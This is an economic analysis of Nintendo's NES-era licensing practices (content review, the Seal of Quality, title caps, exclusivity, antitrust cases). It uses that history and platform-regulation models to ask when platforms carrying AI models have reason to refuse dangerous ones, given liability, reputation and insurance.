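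The reviewers were inconsistent about violence. Douglas Crockford worked on the NES version of *Maniac Mansion*, an adventure game that Jaleco published under licence. *Now You’re Really Playing with Power* (Jerz's Literacy Weblog, 2004) quotes him recalling Jaleco's advice that the worst word of all was "kill", even though killing things was the main activity in most Nintendo games. Jaleco was guessing at what Nintendo would accept, and the 1994 rules did not single out the word.

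*Maniac Mansion* also let players blow up a hamster in a microwave oven. According to Crockford's *The Expurgation of Maniac Mansion for the NES*, Nintendo objected to suggestive content but not to the hamster. Sheff writes that Nintendo made Jaleco remove the scene, but that nobody at Nintendo noticed it until a manager there had approved the game and shops had sold thousands of copies. The two accounts are therefore compatible. By then, Nintendo could change only future cartridges.

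Publishers often cut more than the rules required. A translator of *Final Fantasy VI*, a 1994 game for Nintendo's next console, told an interviewer that a spell called "Holy" was renamed "Pearl", though he thought the original name would probably have been fine. A tester needed 50 or 60 hours to capture all the text for a submission, and a rejection could make the company miss its release date, so it removed anything doubtful in advance. Vague rules and slow reviews therefore affected even games that Nintendo never rejected.

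### The seal

Approved games carried a white-and-gold badge, the Nintendo Seal of Quality. Games with the seal could be placed in Nintendo's shop displays, and licensees could also get promotion in Nintendo's publications and space at its trade fair stand. Nintendo Life, a news site for players, describes the seal as assuring buyers that a game was not the kind of shoddy product that had ruined Atari.

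The seal was a simple way to show buyers that a game had been screened, since a parent in a toy shop could recognise it without knowing anything about games. But it was a crude signal. A game that had barely passed carried the same seal as one of the best on the console, and buyers couldn't tell from the seal whether it stood for freedom from faults, quality or good taste. Nintendo could have printed the forty-point score on the box, which would have given buyers much more information but also advertised the weaknesses of games on which it was earning $5 a copy.

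The seal probably implied more than Nintendo was willing to guarantee. Under the Game Boy Advance contract, Nintendo's approval of a game was not a warranty, and the publisher alone was responsible for the game's quality. That clause applied only between Nintendo and the publisher, not to buyers, and it dates from more than a decade after the NES's peak. In Nintendo Life's view, the seal now means only that a game works on the console.

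### Five games a year

Lincoln defended the cap on new titles as a way to raise quality. He argued that licensees with "only five shots a year" couldn't risk many mistakes.

The argument is sound, but limited. In an invented example, a developer has five games planned for the year and $500,000 left over. It could spend the money on a quick sixth game and earn a profit of $300,000, or on improving the other five and earn $200,000. It would choose the sixth game, but a five-game cap rules that out, so it improves the other five instead. The cap also makes a developer with eight ideas drop three, presumably those it expects to do worst.

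The cap encourages developers to improve their games only if better games sell better. During the 1988 shortage, quality made little difference to sales. Greg Fischbach, a founder of the licensee Acclaim, remembered that "every company sold out every game no matter how good it was". In the example, the $200,000 gain from improving the games then disappears, and the developer may as well keep its $500,000. Nintendo's rationing of cartridges therefore weakened the incentive that its cap was supposed to create.

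The cap also applied to each company separately, with no limit on the total number of games. By 1991, Sheff reports, a hundred companies had Nintendo's seal. At five games each, they could have released 500 new games in a year, more than the 400 or so on sale for the Atari console at the end of 1982. Nintendo kept the total down by controlling whom it licensed, which games it approved and how many cartridges it made. The cap did not screen for quality, since a company that released only two games, both bad, was still within its limit.

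Successful companies found ways to release more than five games a year. In 1987 Konami persuaded Arakawa to let it set up a second company, Ultra Games, with its own licence and its own five titles, which gave Konami ten a year. In Sheff's account Nintendo agreed to this, although Lincoln insisted during the dispute over the shortage that "we have never made exceptions". Nintendo Life presents such labels as a way around the quota, and players often remember Ultra as a trick. Acclaim raised its own limit by buying another licensee, LJN Toys.

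Konami was a capable developer with more games in Japan than it could release in America, and Ultra's first *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* game sold more than four million copies. Ultra is therefore not evidence that the cap let in bad games, and making an exception for Konami could even have raised average quality. But the exception weakened Lincoln's justification for the cap. If Nintendo could tell which developers deserved ten slots, it could have judged every game on its merits without a cap. And once a company could gain slots by buying a competitor, slots would tend to go to whoever could make the most money from them, which might mean a film tie-in rather than a better game.

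Nintendo relaxed the limit in the early 1990s, and Konami closed Ultra in 1992. Nintendo Life credits competition from Sega's Genesis, which gave publishers an alternative. GamesRadar+ attributes Nintendo's easing of its restrictions to political pressure in Washington. Both pressures existed at the time, so either could have been enough.

### Two years on one console

The exclusivity term applied to each game separately. According to Rader, a licensee could not license an NES game for other home video game systems for two years after first selling it. The licensee could still make a different game for Sega, and the wording did not mention home computers. The American contract also barred licensees from selling their NES cartridges outside the United States and Canada.

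Lincoln defended exclusivity, like the cap, as a way to encourage good games. That argument is much weaker for exclusivity, because a developer that can sell a game on two consoles can spread the cost of making it over more sales. At the $13 margin used above, another 20,000 copies on a Sega console would have brought in $260,000, some of which the developer could have spent on improving the game. Exclusivity helped Nintendo mainly by keeping new, popular games off rival machines. Players who wanted those games had to buy an NES, and then bought more cartridges for it.

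Some licensees believed that Nintendo restricted them beyond the terms of the contract. The head of one company told Sheff that if he released games for Sega or criticised the lockout chip, Nintendo would send him fewer cartridges and give his games lower ratings. He spoke anonymously and had an obvious grievance, and Gordon had a much better experience with the ratings. Still, a licensee could not easily have known whether Nintendo was punishing it, because Nintendo both scored the games and decided how many cartridges to supply.

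## Did the licensing raise quality, and what did it cost?

Nintendo's licensing probably kept some bad games off the NES, but the evidence that it saved the industry is weak. American sales recovered after Nintendo arrived with its licences, but it also brought a better console, popular games of its own and heavy advertising. In Japan the same machine succeeded without a lockout chip or a limit on titles. The harms are easier to trace. Developers lost control over how many copies they could sell, rival consoles had too few games, and players probably paid more for cartridges.

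### Sales before and after

*Atari Games v. Nintendo* (Lunney 1989), a law student's prize-winning analysis of the dispute, puts US home video game sales at an estimated $2.3 billion in 1988, up from $100 million in 1985. That was more than Nintendo had forecast, and in 1989 sales may have passed their 1982 peak of $3 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Agrees to Settle FTC Charges* reports that Nintendo had more than 80 percent of the market in 1989, "with total sales reaching $2.7 billion". If that figure covers only Nintendo's sales, the whole market came to a little under $3.4 billion, which fits a $3.4 billion forecast that Lunney takes from the business press. If it covers the whole market, sales were still below the 1982 peak.

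Nintendo sold its first 50,000 American consoles at Christmas 1985, before any company had taken an American licence. Those buyers could choose only Nintendo's own games, so the screening of other companies' games cannot have persuaded them to buy. *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery* (Madanamootoo, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that Nintendo's licences and seal restored buyers' trust, but it doesn't measure trust, and these early sales fit that explanation poorly.

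Lunney thought the old consoles had failed because they weren't good enough. In Lunney's view, even a well-made cartridge that used everything the machine could do soon became boring, and the NES was a better machine. This explanation fits those early sales, but the evidence for it is thin, mainly a magazine's remark that children had exhausted the old machines' tricks. Nintendo's marketing could also explain the sales. *Generation Nintendo* reports that the company began with a $50 million budget and that its managers visited virtually every toy and electronics shop in New York.

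Licensing may have mattered more to shops than to players. Shops had been left with cartridges they couldn't sell, and a supplier that controlled the number of cartridges could promise to prevent another glut. Licensed games also gave players much more to buy from 1986 onwards. But an open console that sold as well as the NES would have attracted developers too, and we can't tell from sales figures whether its games would have been worse.

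### Japan's looser rules

The Famicom, the Japanese version of the console, went on sale in July 1983 without a lockout chip. The first games from another company, two by Hudson, apparently came out a year later, according to NESdev Wiki's *Cartridge and mappers' history*, a page by hobbyists who study the hardware. So for most of the eighteen months it took to sell the first 2.5 million Famicoms, Nintendo was the only company making games for them.

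Nerdly Pleasures' *Nintendo Board and Chip Manufacture and Third Parties* (2021) lists seven early licensees that made their own cartridges and describes the rules for them as loose, mainly a ban on adult games. Hudson and Capcom are not on the list because their cartridges came from Nintendo, so Sheff's account is probably wrong about those two.

These companies used their freedom to design new cartridge chips, which let a console with very little memory run much larger games. Some also added sound. Most American licensees had to choose from Nintendo's chips, so Nintendo's control could hold quality back as well as raise it. That control probably did give players sturdier cartridges. Nintendo let a few American licensees make their own circuit boards, and according to Nerdly Pleasures, nearly all of these were inferior to Nintendo's, with less protection against damage and corrosion.

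Japan is good evidence that the console could flourish without the chip, the five-game cap or two years' exclusivity. It doesn't show how a console would do with no licensing, because even Namco needed an agreement with Nintendo. Sheff reports a glut of poor games in Japan, and *Generation Nintendo* mentions black-market cartridges there. Japanese retailers may also have been more forgiving than American ones, because they had not just been through a crash.

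### Markets with no gatekeeper

Anyone could write and sell a game for a home computer. *Generation Nintendo* puts 1989 sales at about $230 million for computer games and $1.5 billion for Nintendo cartridges. Much of that gap had causes other than licensing. A Commodore 64 with its disk drive cost far more than an NES, and its owner had to type commands, wait for games to load and swap disks. Computer owners could also copy games, and many publishers believed that copying cost them at least half their revenue.

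The computer game market's survival is more informative than its size. The market had a bad year in 1989 but grew by a double-digit percentage in 1990, and it included large strategy and adventure games of kinds that rarely suited a console. An open market could evidently last, at least among older and richer players who would put up with the inconvenience.

Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games, is a much larger test. It charges developers $100 to submit a game and has no quality check before release. Madanamootoo counts 268 new games on Steam in 2010 and 16,939 in 2024. In each year from 2023 to 2025, between 43 and 50 percent of new games got fewer than ten reviews. The typical developer does badly, but the market has not collapsed. Steam's estimated revenue was $15.0 billion in 2024 and $16.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2025.

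However, Steam could not have reproduced the 1983 crash, because downloads leave no unsold stock for shops to dump at $5 and players can read reviews before they pay. Games for an NES without licensing would have been sold in 1987 through toy shops, which could be left with unsold stock, to parents who had no reviews to read.

Nintendo has become less selective. HackerNoon's *Shovelware and asset flipping*, an opinion piece, complains of low-effort games in the online shop for Nintendo's Switch console. Nintendo could still reject those games, but it takes roughly 30 percent of each sale.

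### Were licensed games better?

Nobody appears to have measured whether licensed NES games were better than unlicensed ones. Ellington, Pramanik and Robinson (2026) compared users' ratings of games on current Nintendo, Xbox, PlayStation and PC systems, and someone could try the same with licensed and unlicensed NES games. The result would be hard to interpret because most capable developers took a licence, so unlicensed games could be worse on average even if Nintendo's evaluation never improved a game.

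Tengen's games show that a licence was a poor guide to quality, since Nintendo had approved some of them before Tengen sold them without one. The blog post *Tengen and its legal battles with Nintendo* rates some of Tengen's later games lower, but still above the typical unlicensed publisher's. This is one enthusiast's opinion, though it may well be right.

The best direct evidence that Nintendo's review improved games is anecdotal. Will Harvey, for instance, found most of its suggestions for *Immortal* sensible. But *Nintendo Content Policy* reports that on the Super NES, the NES's successor, Nintendo made Acclaim recolour the blood in the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* as white sweat and remove its goriest moves. The version for Sega's Genesis kept both and sold more than twice as well. Other differences between the consoles may have contributed, but many buyers clearly disagreed with Nintendo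 about what made a game better.

Lunney argued that Nintendo could have found out how much players valued its approval by licensing its seal separately from the right to run on the console. If players valued the seal, they would pay more for games that had it, and developers would apply for it without being forced to. Nintendo could reply that a player who bought a bad unapproved game might blame the console and give up on it. Lunney answered that Nintendo should then tell the public which games it had approved.

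Nintendo's worry was reasonable in 1985, when shops and parents had just been through the crash and nobody knew the seal. It was much less justified by 1989, when the NES was expected to be in 19 million homes by the end of the year. A voluntary seal might have failed in 1985 but worked well a few years later.

### What players paid

Nintendo could have profited from its position by letting anyone make cartridges and charging a high price for the console. Instead, it sold the console cheaply and took a margin on every cartridge. Lunney compared the two strategies using an invented demand curve, in which a console costs $100 to supply and 8 million people would buy one at that price. Players' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

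| | Everything sold at cost | High price for the console | $20 margin on each cartridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Console price | $100 | $300 | $100 |
| Players' gain | $1.6 billion | $400 million | $76 million |
| Nintendo's extra profit | None | $800 million | $1.52 billion |
| Value lost because people go without | None | $400 million | $4 million |

The last column assumes that people buy cartridges exactly in proportion to how much they value the console. Someone who values the console at $100 more than it costs buys five cartridges and pays Nintendo an extra $100. A keener player buys twenty cartridges and pays an extra $400. So Nintendo charges almost everyone close to the most they would pay. Nearly everyone who wants a console gets one, but Nintendo takes most of the benefit.

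Lunney thought that assumption was almost certainly false, since some people love a few games and others mildly enjoy many. The real effect would lie between the last two columns. Families could also try a cheap console before spending much, an advantage the table leaves out.

Prices suggest that players paid a margin on cartridges. Lunney puts the 1989 price of a cartridge for the old, open Atari console at about $10. Nintendo charged its licensees $9 to $14 a cartridge, before their own costs and the shop's. The comparison is rough because the Atari games were older and smaller.

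### Developers and rival consoles

Nintendo's control of supply was often the license term that hurt developers most. An Atari Games executive told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that Atari Games could get "only a small fraction" of the games it wanted into the market. The company put its losses at $30 million or more. It was suing Nintendo, so readers should treat the figure with caution, but other licensees also received far fewer cartridges than they ordered in 1988.

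Licensees also had to sell under Nintendo's trademark. Lunney argued that someone who loved *RBI Baseball* would remember Nintendo's name rather than Atari Games', which would make it harder for a licensee to launch its own console. This probably mattered less to companies with no console to launch, such as Konami.

Exclusivity did more harm to rivals. Only a few games became big hits each year, and a publisher that had to choose one console would usually choose Nintendo's, which had about 75 percent of the market. Each hit brought Nintendo more players, which gave the next publisher more reason to choose it too. Sega had no more than 10 to 15 percent of the market through 1991, according to a passage from Sheff in MuckRock's *The People Versus Mario*.

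A later study casts some doubt on how much exclusive games matter. Prieger and Hu found that one more exclusive game added almost nothing to demand for the PlayStation 2, Xbox or GameCube, the main consoles of the early 2000s. But they measured the effect of one additional game in a market with three strong consoles. In the late 1980s Nintendo was tying up most of the popular games at once, which left rivals with little to sell.

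### The antitrust record

American authorities did act against Nintendo, but over the price of its console. New York and Maryland alleged that Nintendo unlawfully fixed the retail price of the NES between March 1987 and December 1990. New York's attorney general said Nintendo had coerced shops into charging at least $99.99 and threatened to slow deliveries to those that cut prices by as little as six cents. Nintendo denied breaking the law but settled, on terms set out in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Settlement Agreement* (1991).

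Other states could join the settlement, and 39 took part in all, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nintendo agreed to pay them $4.75 million, including $1.75 million for costs. It also agreed to honour up to $25 million in $5 coupons for people who had bought the console. If customers redeemed less than $5 million, Nintendo would pay the states the difference.

The coupons were good only for Nintendo cartridges. Since Nintendo made about $5 on a licensed cartridge, a coupon that prompted someone to buy an extra game may have cost it almost nothing. The agreement did stop Nintendo from raising its wholesale game prices while the coupons were valid. Atari Corp. and Sega objected to the accompanying Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order, but MuckRock reports that the FTC did not change it.

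The settlement expressly excluded claims under the part of American law that forbids monopolising a market. A jury considered such claims in a separate case. Atari Corp., a computer and console maker unrelated to Atari Games, had sued in 1989, claiming that Nintendo's practices kept good games off Atari Corp.'s machines. On 1 May 1992, after an eleven-week trial, the jury found that Nintendo had market power but had not intended to monopolise the market, and that its licensing had not caused Atari Corp. any damages (USA Today's *Decisionline*, 1992).

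Nintendo announced in December 1992 that the FTC had closed a two-year monopoly inquiry without taking action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1992). The Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* reports that in its 1994 settlement, Atari Games dropped its own competition claim, agreed to pay Nintendo and became a licensee again.

Nintendo's licensing therefore survived the legal challenge. But the jury had to decide whether the licensing had injured Atari Corp., and did not have to work out how much licensees had lost or players had overpaid.

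### How the terms loosened

In the early 1990s, American publishers gained the freedom to put their games on rival consoles and decide how many copies to order, according to GamesRadar+. Motherboard's *How third-party game devs reverse engineered their way onto your consoles* quotes the view that the lawsuits and the FTC inquiry together made Nintendo ease its restrictions. If so, Nintendo was responding to the threat of losing, since it never lost a case over its licence terms.

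Competition from Sega was probably at least as important. By 1996 Sega had reached 50 percent of the North American market, according to Time Extension's *Former Sega boss reveals his true feelings for his Nintendo rival* (2022). GamesBeat's *Nintendo’s biggest successes — and fumbles — from the era of the Super NES* reports that Genesis games typically cost $10 to $20 less than Super NES games. A publisher that disliked Nintendo's terms could now sell to another large group of customers, and each game released for the Genesis made Sega stronger.

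Sony put more pressure on Nintendo with the PlayStation, which it launched in Japan in December 1994. Sony charged for licences too, but *Putting the “J” in the RPG, Part 2* (2023), a history of the period, describes Sony's financial terms and support for developers as better than Nintendo's. Sony also had few games of its own to favour. PlayStation games came on compact discs, which dozens of factories could press quickly and cheaply, so a publisher with a sudden hit did not have to wait for Nintendo to make more cartridges.

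Square's defection hurt Nintendo more than any other developer's. Nintendo owned a substantial part of the Japanese company, whose *Final Fantasy* games had sold more than 9 million copies in Japan. On 12 January 1996, Square announced that *Final Fantasy VII* would be a PlayStation game. Sony had offered to take an extremely low royalty on each copy and pay for much of the marketing. Nintendo sold its Square shares and refused Square's calls for five years.

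Hironobu Sakaguchi, who created *Final Fantasy*, has said that the choice was between compact discs and cartridges, not between Sony and Nintendo. In Automaton's *Final Fantasy’s original creator reveals why FFVII was released on PlayStation* (2024), he says that the game's graphics and film sequences needed the space on a disc, and that a cartridge would have pushed the price above 10,000 yen. The previous game had cost 11,400 yen on a Nintendo cartridge. *Final Fantasy VII* came on three discs and cost 6,800 yen, about 40 percent less.

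Square's move was partly about technology, but Nintendo's choice of technology was tied to its licensing. Cartridges benefited players by starting instantly. They also kept production in factories that Nintendo controlled, and many in the industry suspected that this was why Nintendo kept using them. Once Sony offered a cheaper way to make games, that control became a reason to leave. Square still needed a console maker's permission to publish, but it could now choose which console maker to work with.

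In Europe, regulators did force changes to the licences. The European Commission, the EU's competition authority, opened an inquiry in 1995 and issued formal objections in 1996, after which Nintendo, Sega and Sony all changed their terms, according to CMS's *Commission opens proceedings against Nintendo’s distribution practices*. Sony's new policy was to test games only against clear criteria, CMS's *Intellectual Property* reports. The Commission's 2002 fine of €149 million against Nintendo instead concerned cross-border trade and prices, according to Pinsent Masons' *Commission fines Nintendo for anti-trust violations*.

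Sega's revised European terms of 1997 came close to what Lunney had proposed eight years earlier. GameSpot's *European Commission Targets Sega* reports that Sega dropped its limits on the number of games and required approval only for games whose publishers wanted to use Sega's trademark. Comparing European games from before and after the change might show whether compulsory approval had made them better, but nobody seems to have tried it.

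## When does a platform owner gain from policing what it carries?

A platform owner gains from refusing a product when carrying it would cost the owner more than it brings in. Bad games cost Nintendo sales because the people they disappointed were its own customers. A company that distributes AI models has much less reason to refuse one that would injure people who aren't its customers. Lawsuits, a damaged reputation and worried customers can make the distributor bear some of the cost of those injuries, but it may keep carrying a dangerous model unless its losses exceed what the model earns.

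### Platforms as private regulators

*Platform Rules* (Boudreau and Hagiu, 2008) treats a platform's owner as a private regulator that decides who may join and how members may deal with one another, much as a government agency does for an industry. Prices are only one of its tools. *Platforms with Restrictive Licensing* (Hogendorn, 2020) retells three of Boudreau and Hagiu's cases. TopCoder, which ran contests to match clients with programmers, barred the programmers from dealing directly with the clients. Roppongi Hills, a property development in Tokyo, required its shops to offer something unavailable anywhere else. Business schools limit the time their professors may spend on consulting.

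A private regulator and a public one would aim at different totals. Let *v*ᵢ be the value that the platform creates for participant *i*, who may be a player, a developer or anyone else who uses it. A public regulator would choose the rules that maximise

Σ *v*ᵢ,

the total value to everyone on the platform. The owner keeps only a share *s*ᵢ of each participant's value, through prices, fees and royalties, so it chooses the rules that maximise

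Σ *s*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

If a platform owner kept the same share of everyone's value, it would choose the same rules as a public regulator, since 20 percent of a total is largest when the total is largest. Their choices can differ when the shares are unequal. Suppose an owner keeps 50 percent of what developers gain and 10 percent of what players gain, and a new rule would make developers $20 million better off and players $30 million worse off. A public regulator would reject the rule because it destroys $10 million of value. The owner would adopt it because it would gain $10 million from developers and lose $3 million from players.

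Boudreau and Hagiu also see advantages in private regulation. A platform owner usually has better information than a government because it deals with the participants every day. Nintendo, for example, saw every licensed game before manufacturing its cartridges. An owner also has a stronger incentive to get the rules right, because it keeps part of any value the rules create. Finally, it has more tools. A government mostly has laws and penalties, while Nintendo could redesign the console, set the price of a cartridge, or give a good game more space in its magazine.

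These advantages help an owner reach its goal, but that goal may be the wrong one. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, summarise a 2022 paper by Teh on shopping platforms that set a minimum quality for sellers. A minimum standard saves buyers time searching, which makes sellers compete harder. Depending on how it charges fees, the platform may admit too many sellers or too few.

### How many games, and how good

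Console makers turn away developers who would pay the royalty. Hagiu (2009), in *Quantity vs. Quality and Exclusion by Two-Sided Platforms*, explains why this can be profitable. Players value both the number of games and their average quality. Excluding bad games raises the average but reduces the number, so it is profitable when players care a lot about average quality and little about the number of games.

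In an invented example, 100 developers each offer one game, and 60 of the games are good. A player values a console at $1 per available game, plus an amount *w* times the share of those games that are good.

| Weight on average quality (*w*) | Console's value with all 100 games | Console's value with only the 60 good games | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $100 + $30 = $130 | $60 + $50 = $110 | Admit all |
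| $150 | $100 + $90 = $190 | $60 + $150 = $210 | Exclude the bad games |

The break-even weight is $100. One might expect exclusion to become more attractive when bad games are more common, but Hagiu found that the effect could go either way. In this example it makes no difference at all. If only 10 of the 100 games were good, excluding the rest would raise the average far more, but it would also remove 90 games instead of 40, and the break-even weight would still be $100. (The example ignores the royalties the owner gives up, which make exclusion less attractive.)

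Buyers care most about average quality when they can't tell which games are good, as in the lemons problem. Hagiu's trade-off between the quantity and quality of games therefore helps explain why Nintendo screened games strictly while Valve admits almost everything.

A platform owner can also have reasons other than quality to limit the number of products. Casadesus-Masanell and Halaburda (2012) show that a platform can gain from offering fewer applications even when its users like variety.

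Later research by Peng Huang, Gaoyan Lyu and Yi Xu is much less favourable to excluding bad developers. It compares exclusion with paying good developers to join and with making first-party products as ways of raising quality. Maryland Smith's *Here's What Killed Atari And How Today's Platforms Can Avoid The Same* (2021) quotes Huang's conclusion that exclusion "is never the best" and always does worse than subsidies. Subsidies worked best when good and bad developers were about equally common, while first-party products were more likely to be the best choice when, for example, 90 percent of outside developers were bad. On this view, Nintendo might have earned more by rewarding good developers than by turning bad ones away.

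This result probably holds better for games than for dangerous AI models. Excellent new games can make up for a dull one because players can ignore it, but harmless AI models don't make up for one that is used to plan an attack. When one product can do great damage, average quality matters little and the platform has to keep that product out.

### When a ban on outside projects helps

Nintendo also restricted what its licensees could do elsewhere, as platform owners often do. Economists tend to suspect that such terms are meant to harm rivals, but Hogendorn built a model in which they can have an innocent purpose.

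In Hogendorn's model, each developer can make one product for the platform and another, unrelated one to sell elsewhere. Customers decide whether to join the platform based on the number of products on it and their average quality. If there are *n* developers, an improvement to one developer's product raises the average by only 1/*n* of that improvement, and every developer shares the benefit. Each developer therefore puts too little effort into its platform product, much as herders overuse a common pasture. Hogendorn calls this a "quality commons".

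Some developers, whom he calls neutral, can work on both products without either one suffering. For the others, whom he calls substitutes, each product makes the other more costly to improve, perhaps because they have only one talented designer. Left alone, they choose these levels of quality for the platform product:

- neutral developer: *βv*/2
- substitute developer: 2*βv*/3 − *p*/3

Here *βv* measures how much a developer earns when its product helps attract customers, and *p* is the price that quality fetches outside the platform. With *βv* = 6 and *p* = 6, a neutral developer chooses quality 3 and a substitute developer chooses quality 2. With equal numbers of each, average quality is 2.5. A ban on outside projects brings everyone to 3. The platform's revenue in the model rises with the square of average quality, so the ban increases revenue by 44 percent (9 ÷ 6.25 = 1.44).

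The ban also eliminates every outside product, including the harmless ones made by neutral developers. If customers valued those products highly, society loses more than it gains. But the owner profits either way, as long as developers still join, because it earned nothing from the outside products. So an owner's wish to impose a restriction is poor evidence that the restriction benefits society.

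The ban also does little to solve the commons problem. If the developers could agree on quality among themselves, they would choose a level *n* times as high as the ban produces.

Hogendorn's model offers only modest support for Nintendo's two-year exclusivity. He assumes that the outside product doesn't compete with anything on the platform, and he treats keeping products from a rival platform as a separate motive. Converting a game for Sega took programmers' time, so a little of his argument may apply, but the exclusivity term left licensees free to spend that time on a different Sega game.

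### Harm to people outside the platform

A player who bought a bad NES game was a participant in the platform, so Nintendo shared in the player's loss. A person who falls ill in an attack that an AI model helped to plan may have no connection with the platform. Boudreau and Hagiu's totals cover only the platform's participants, so neither includes this person's loss. A public regulator could and should add harm to outsiders to its total, but the platform's owner has no commercial reason to do so because it bears none of that loss.

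Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, make the closest published argument, about social media and online shops. They use the term "involuntary bystanders" for people whom a platform can harm even if they don't use it, and compare the platform to a factory that has little financial reason to limit its pollution. Fake sexual videos of Taylor Swift, for example, harmed her whether or not she used the sites that carried them. Platforms may even profit from the people who do the damage, because those people buy things, see advertisements and attract other users. Spier and Van Loo conclude that the economic case for making platforms pay is strongest when the victims are bystanders. They don't discuss catalogues of AI models, but their reasoning readily applies to them, since a catalogue earns money from a dangerous model in the same way as from any other.

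In a hypothetical case, an AI model creates $40 million of value for its users and developer, and the platform keeps 25 percent of that, or $10 million. The model's expected harm to outsiders is $50 million, so society would be $10 million better off without it. The platform still gains from carrying the model if it has to bear less than $10 million of that harm.

| Share of outside harm the platform bears | Cost to the platform | Platform's result if it admits the model | Decision |
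| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | Gains $10 million | Admit |
| 5 percent | $2.5 million | Gains $7.5 million | Admit |
| 20 percent | $10 million | Breaks even | Indifferent |
| 25 percent | $12.5 million | Loses $2.5 million | Refuse |
| 100 percent | $50 million | Loses $40 million | Refuse |

The platform refuses this model only if it bears more than 20 percent of the harm. In general, an owner that keeps a share *s* of a product's value *V* and bears a share *h* of its outside harm *H* refuses when

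*hH* > *sV*.

Society should refuse when *H* > *V*. The two rules agree in every case only if *h* equals *s*, which here means the platform bears 25 percent of the harm. A platform that bore all the harm would be too strict. It would refuse a model with $15 million of expected harm because that exceeds its own $10 million, even though the model would leave society $25 million better off.

Finding the dangerous model also costs money. Suppose that one model in ten is like the one in the example, that the other nine are harmless, and that a safety evaluation costs $500,000 per model. Testing all ten costs the platform $5 million, and refusing the dangerous one costs it another $10 million in income. The platform now gains from testing only if it bears more than 30 percent of the harm. If developers paid for the evaluations, as they would if they had to submit a safety certificate with each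 model, the threshold would return to 20 percent.

Hua and Spier's formal model leads to the same condition. In it, a platform charges firms a fee *p* each time they interact with a user. Harmful firms cause damage with probability *θ*, and the platform then pays damages *w*. Blocking a harmful firm saves the platform *θw* on average but loses it the fee *p*, so the platform looks for harmful firms only if *θw* is greater than *p*. Without liability, *w* is zero and the platform doesn't look. In their main version the victims are users, but they note that the analysis would be the same for bystanders or society at large.

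They also find that a higher fee can sometimes screen out harmful firms. If harmful firms can afford less than safe ones, a liable platform raises its fee to drive them out. If they can afford more, the platform has to find and block them. Harmful AI developers can probably afford more, because skipping safety work lowers their costs and leaves more money for fees.

### Would reputation be enough?

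A platform that carried a model used in an attack might lose customers who were disgusted but unharmed. Judging by share prices, such losses are usually small. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that British financial regulators announced between 2001 and 2011. The regulators published nothing about a case until it was over and they had set the fine, so any fall in the share price beyond the size of the payment was a fairly clean measure of lost reputation. That loss was nearly nine times the fine when a company had harmed its customers or investors, but the share price did not react when the company had harmed people who did not trade with it, as in money-laundering cases.

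Studies of pollution also suggest that companies suffer little reputational loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss was due to reputational damage. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* covers 73 incidents at oil and electricity companies between 1970 and 1992 and reports no significant market response overall.

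There is some evidence that customers do sometimes punish companies for harm to strangers. *Yes corporate social misbehavior harms your brand globally*, from the Strategic Management Society, describes a study of 335 subsidiaries in 109 markets, in which pollution, corruption and sweatshops in a company's supply chain reduced its sales abroad. But the drop in sales may still be far smaller than the harm, and in the example above, damage to the platform's reputation alone would have to cost it a fifth of that harm.

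None of these studies covers anything like a mass-casualty attack traced to a named AI model. The public might react much more strongly to such an attack than to a fine for lax money-laundering checks. Or it might blame the attacker and the developer, and forget which website carried the model.

### Liability and insurance

The law could make a platform pay for harm caused by what it carries. Spier and Van Loo accept that the person who causes harm should normally bear the cost, since that person can usually prevent it most cheaply. Online, however, that person may be anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay. Hua and Spier find no need to make the platform liable too if the firms on it can pay in full for the harm they cause and are required to do so. A large AI developer could pay $50 million, but a small team that publishes a model's weights probably couldn't.

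In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for content that their users post, though it is unclear whether a court would treat an AI model as such content. Platforms' liability for physical goods is unsettled. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon was not the seller of other companies' products on its site, but California courts ruled against Amazon over a laptop battery in 2020 and a hoverboard in 2021.

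Copyright is the main exception. Congress left platforms partly liable for their users' infringements, which Spier and Van Loo attribute largely to the political influence of the victims, Hollywood and its allies. The future victims of an AI model don't know who they are and can't lobby.

Liability can also discourage screening if courts apply it badly. In the 1990s, American courts gave great weight to whether an online service edited its users' posts. Spier and Van Loo criticise this approach because it let a service use its own inaction as a defence. They want courts to ask what a platform could have prevented, whether or not it tried. Under the 1990s approach, an AI platform that required safety certificates could face more lawsuits than one that admitted every model.

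Even a well-designed liability rule can't make a company pay more than it has. The $50 million of expected harm might be a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster. A platform worth $2 billion could pay at most 4 percent of that. Its expected cost would be only $2 million, so it would still admit the model. Liability should therefore influence the largest cloud companies more than a small website that hosts weights.

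Insurance could help, but only if the platform is liable for harm to third parties. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so without that liability it has no reason to try to prevent the harm. Suppose the platform is liable for 30 percent of the harm in the example and must carry insurance. If the insurer prices each model separately, it will charge at least $15 million to cover this one, and the platform will refuse the model. If the insurer charges one premium for the whole catalogue without examining the models, carrying this one adds nothing to the platform's costs, and insurance removes the incentive liability gave the platform to refuse it. An insurer that expected to pay claims might well ask for safety certificates itself.

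### Customers who demand safety

Many AI platforms sell mainly to businesses, which can read evaluation reports and negotiate contracts. In a second version of Hua and Spier's model, buyers can decline to deal with a firm. If they can see how carefully the platform screens and they bear all the harm themselves, liability is unnecessary and may reduce welfare. In slides for a talk at the US Federal Trade Commission, Spier (2023) shows that competition between two very similar platforms may also make a liability rule unnecessary, because the safer one attracts users from the other.

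All of this concerns harm to the buyers themselves. A bank wants a model that won't leak its data or mislead its customers. It gains nothing when the platform refuses a different model that could help a stranger make a weapon, and it can avoid that model by choosing another from the same catalogue. A player who had bought three bad cartridges, by contrast, might have given up on the whole console.

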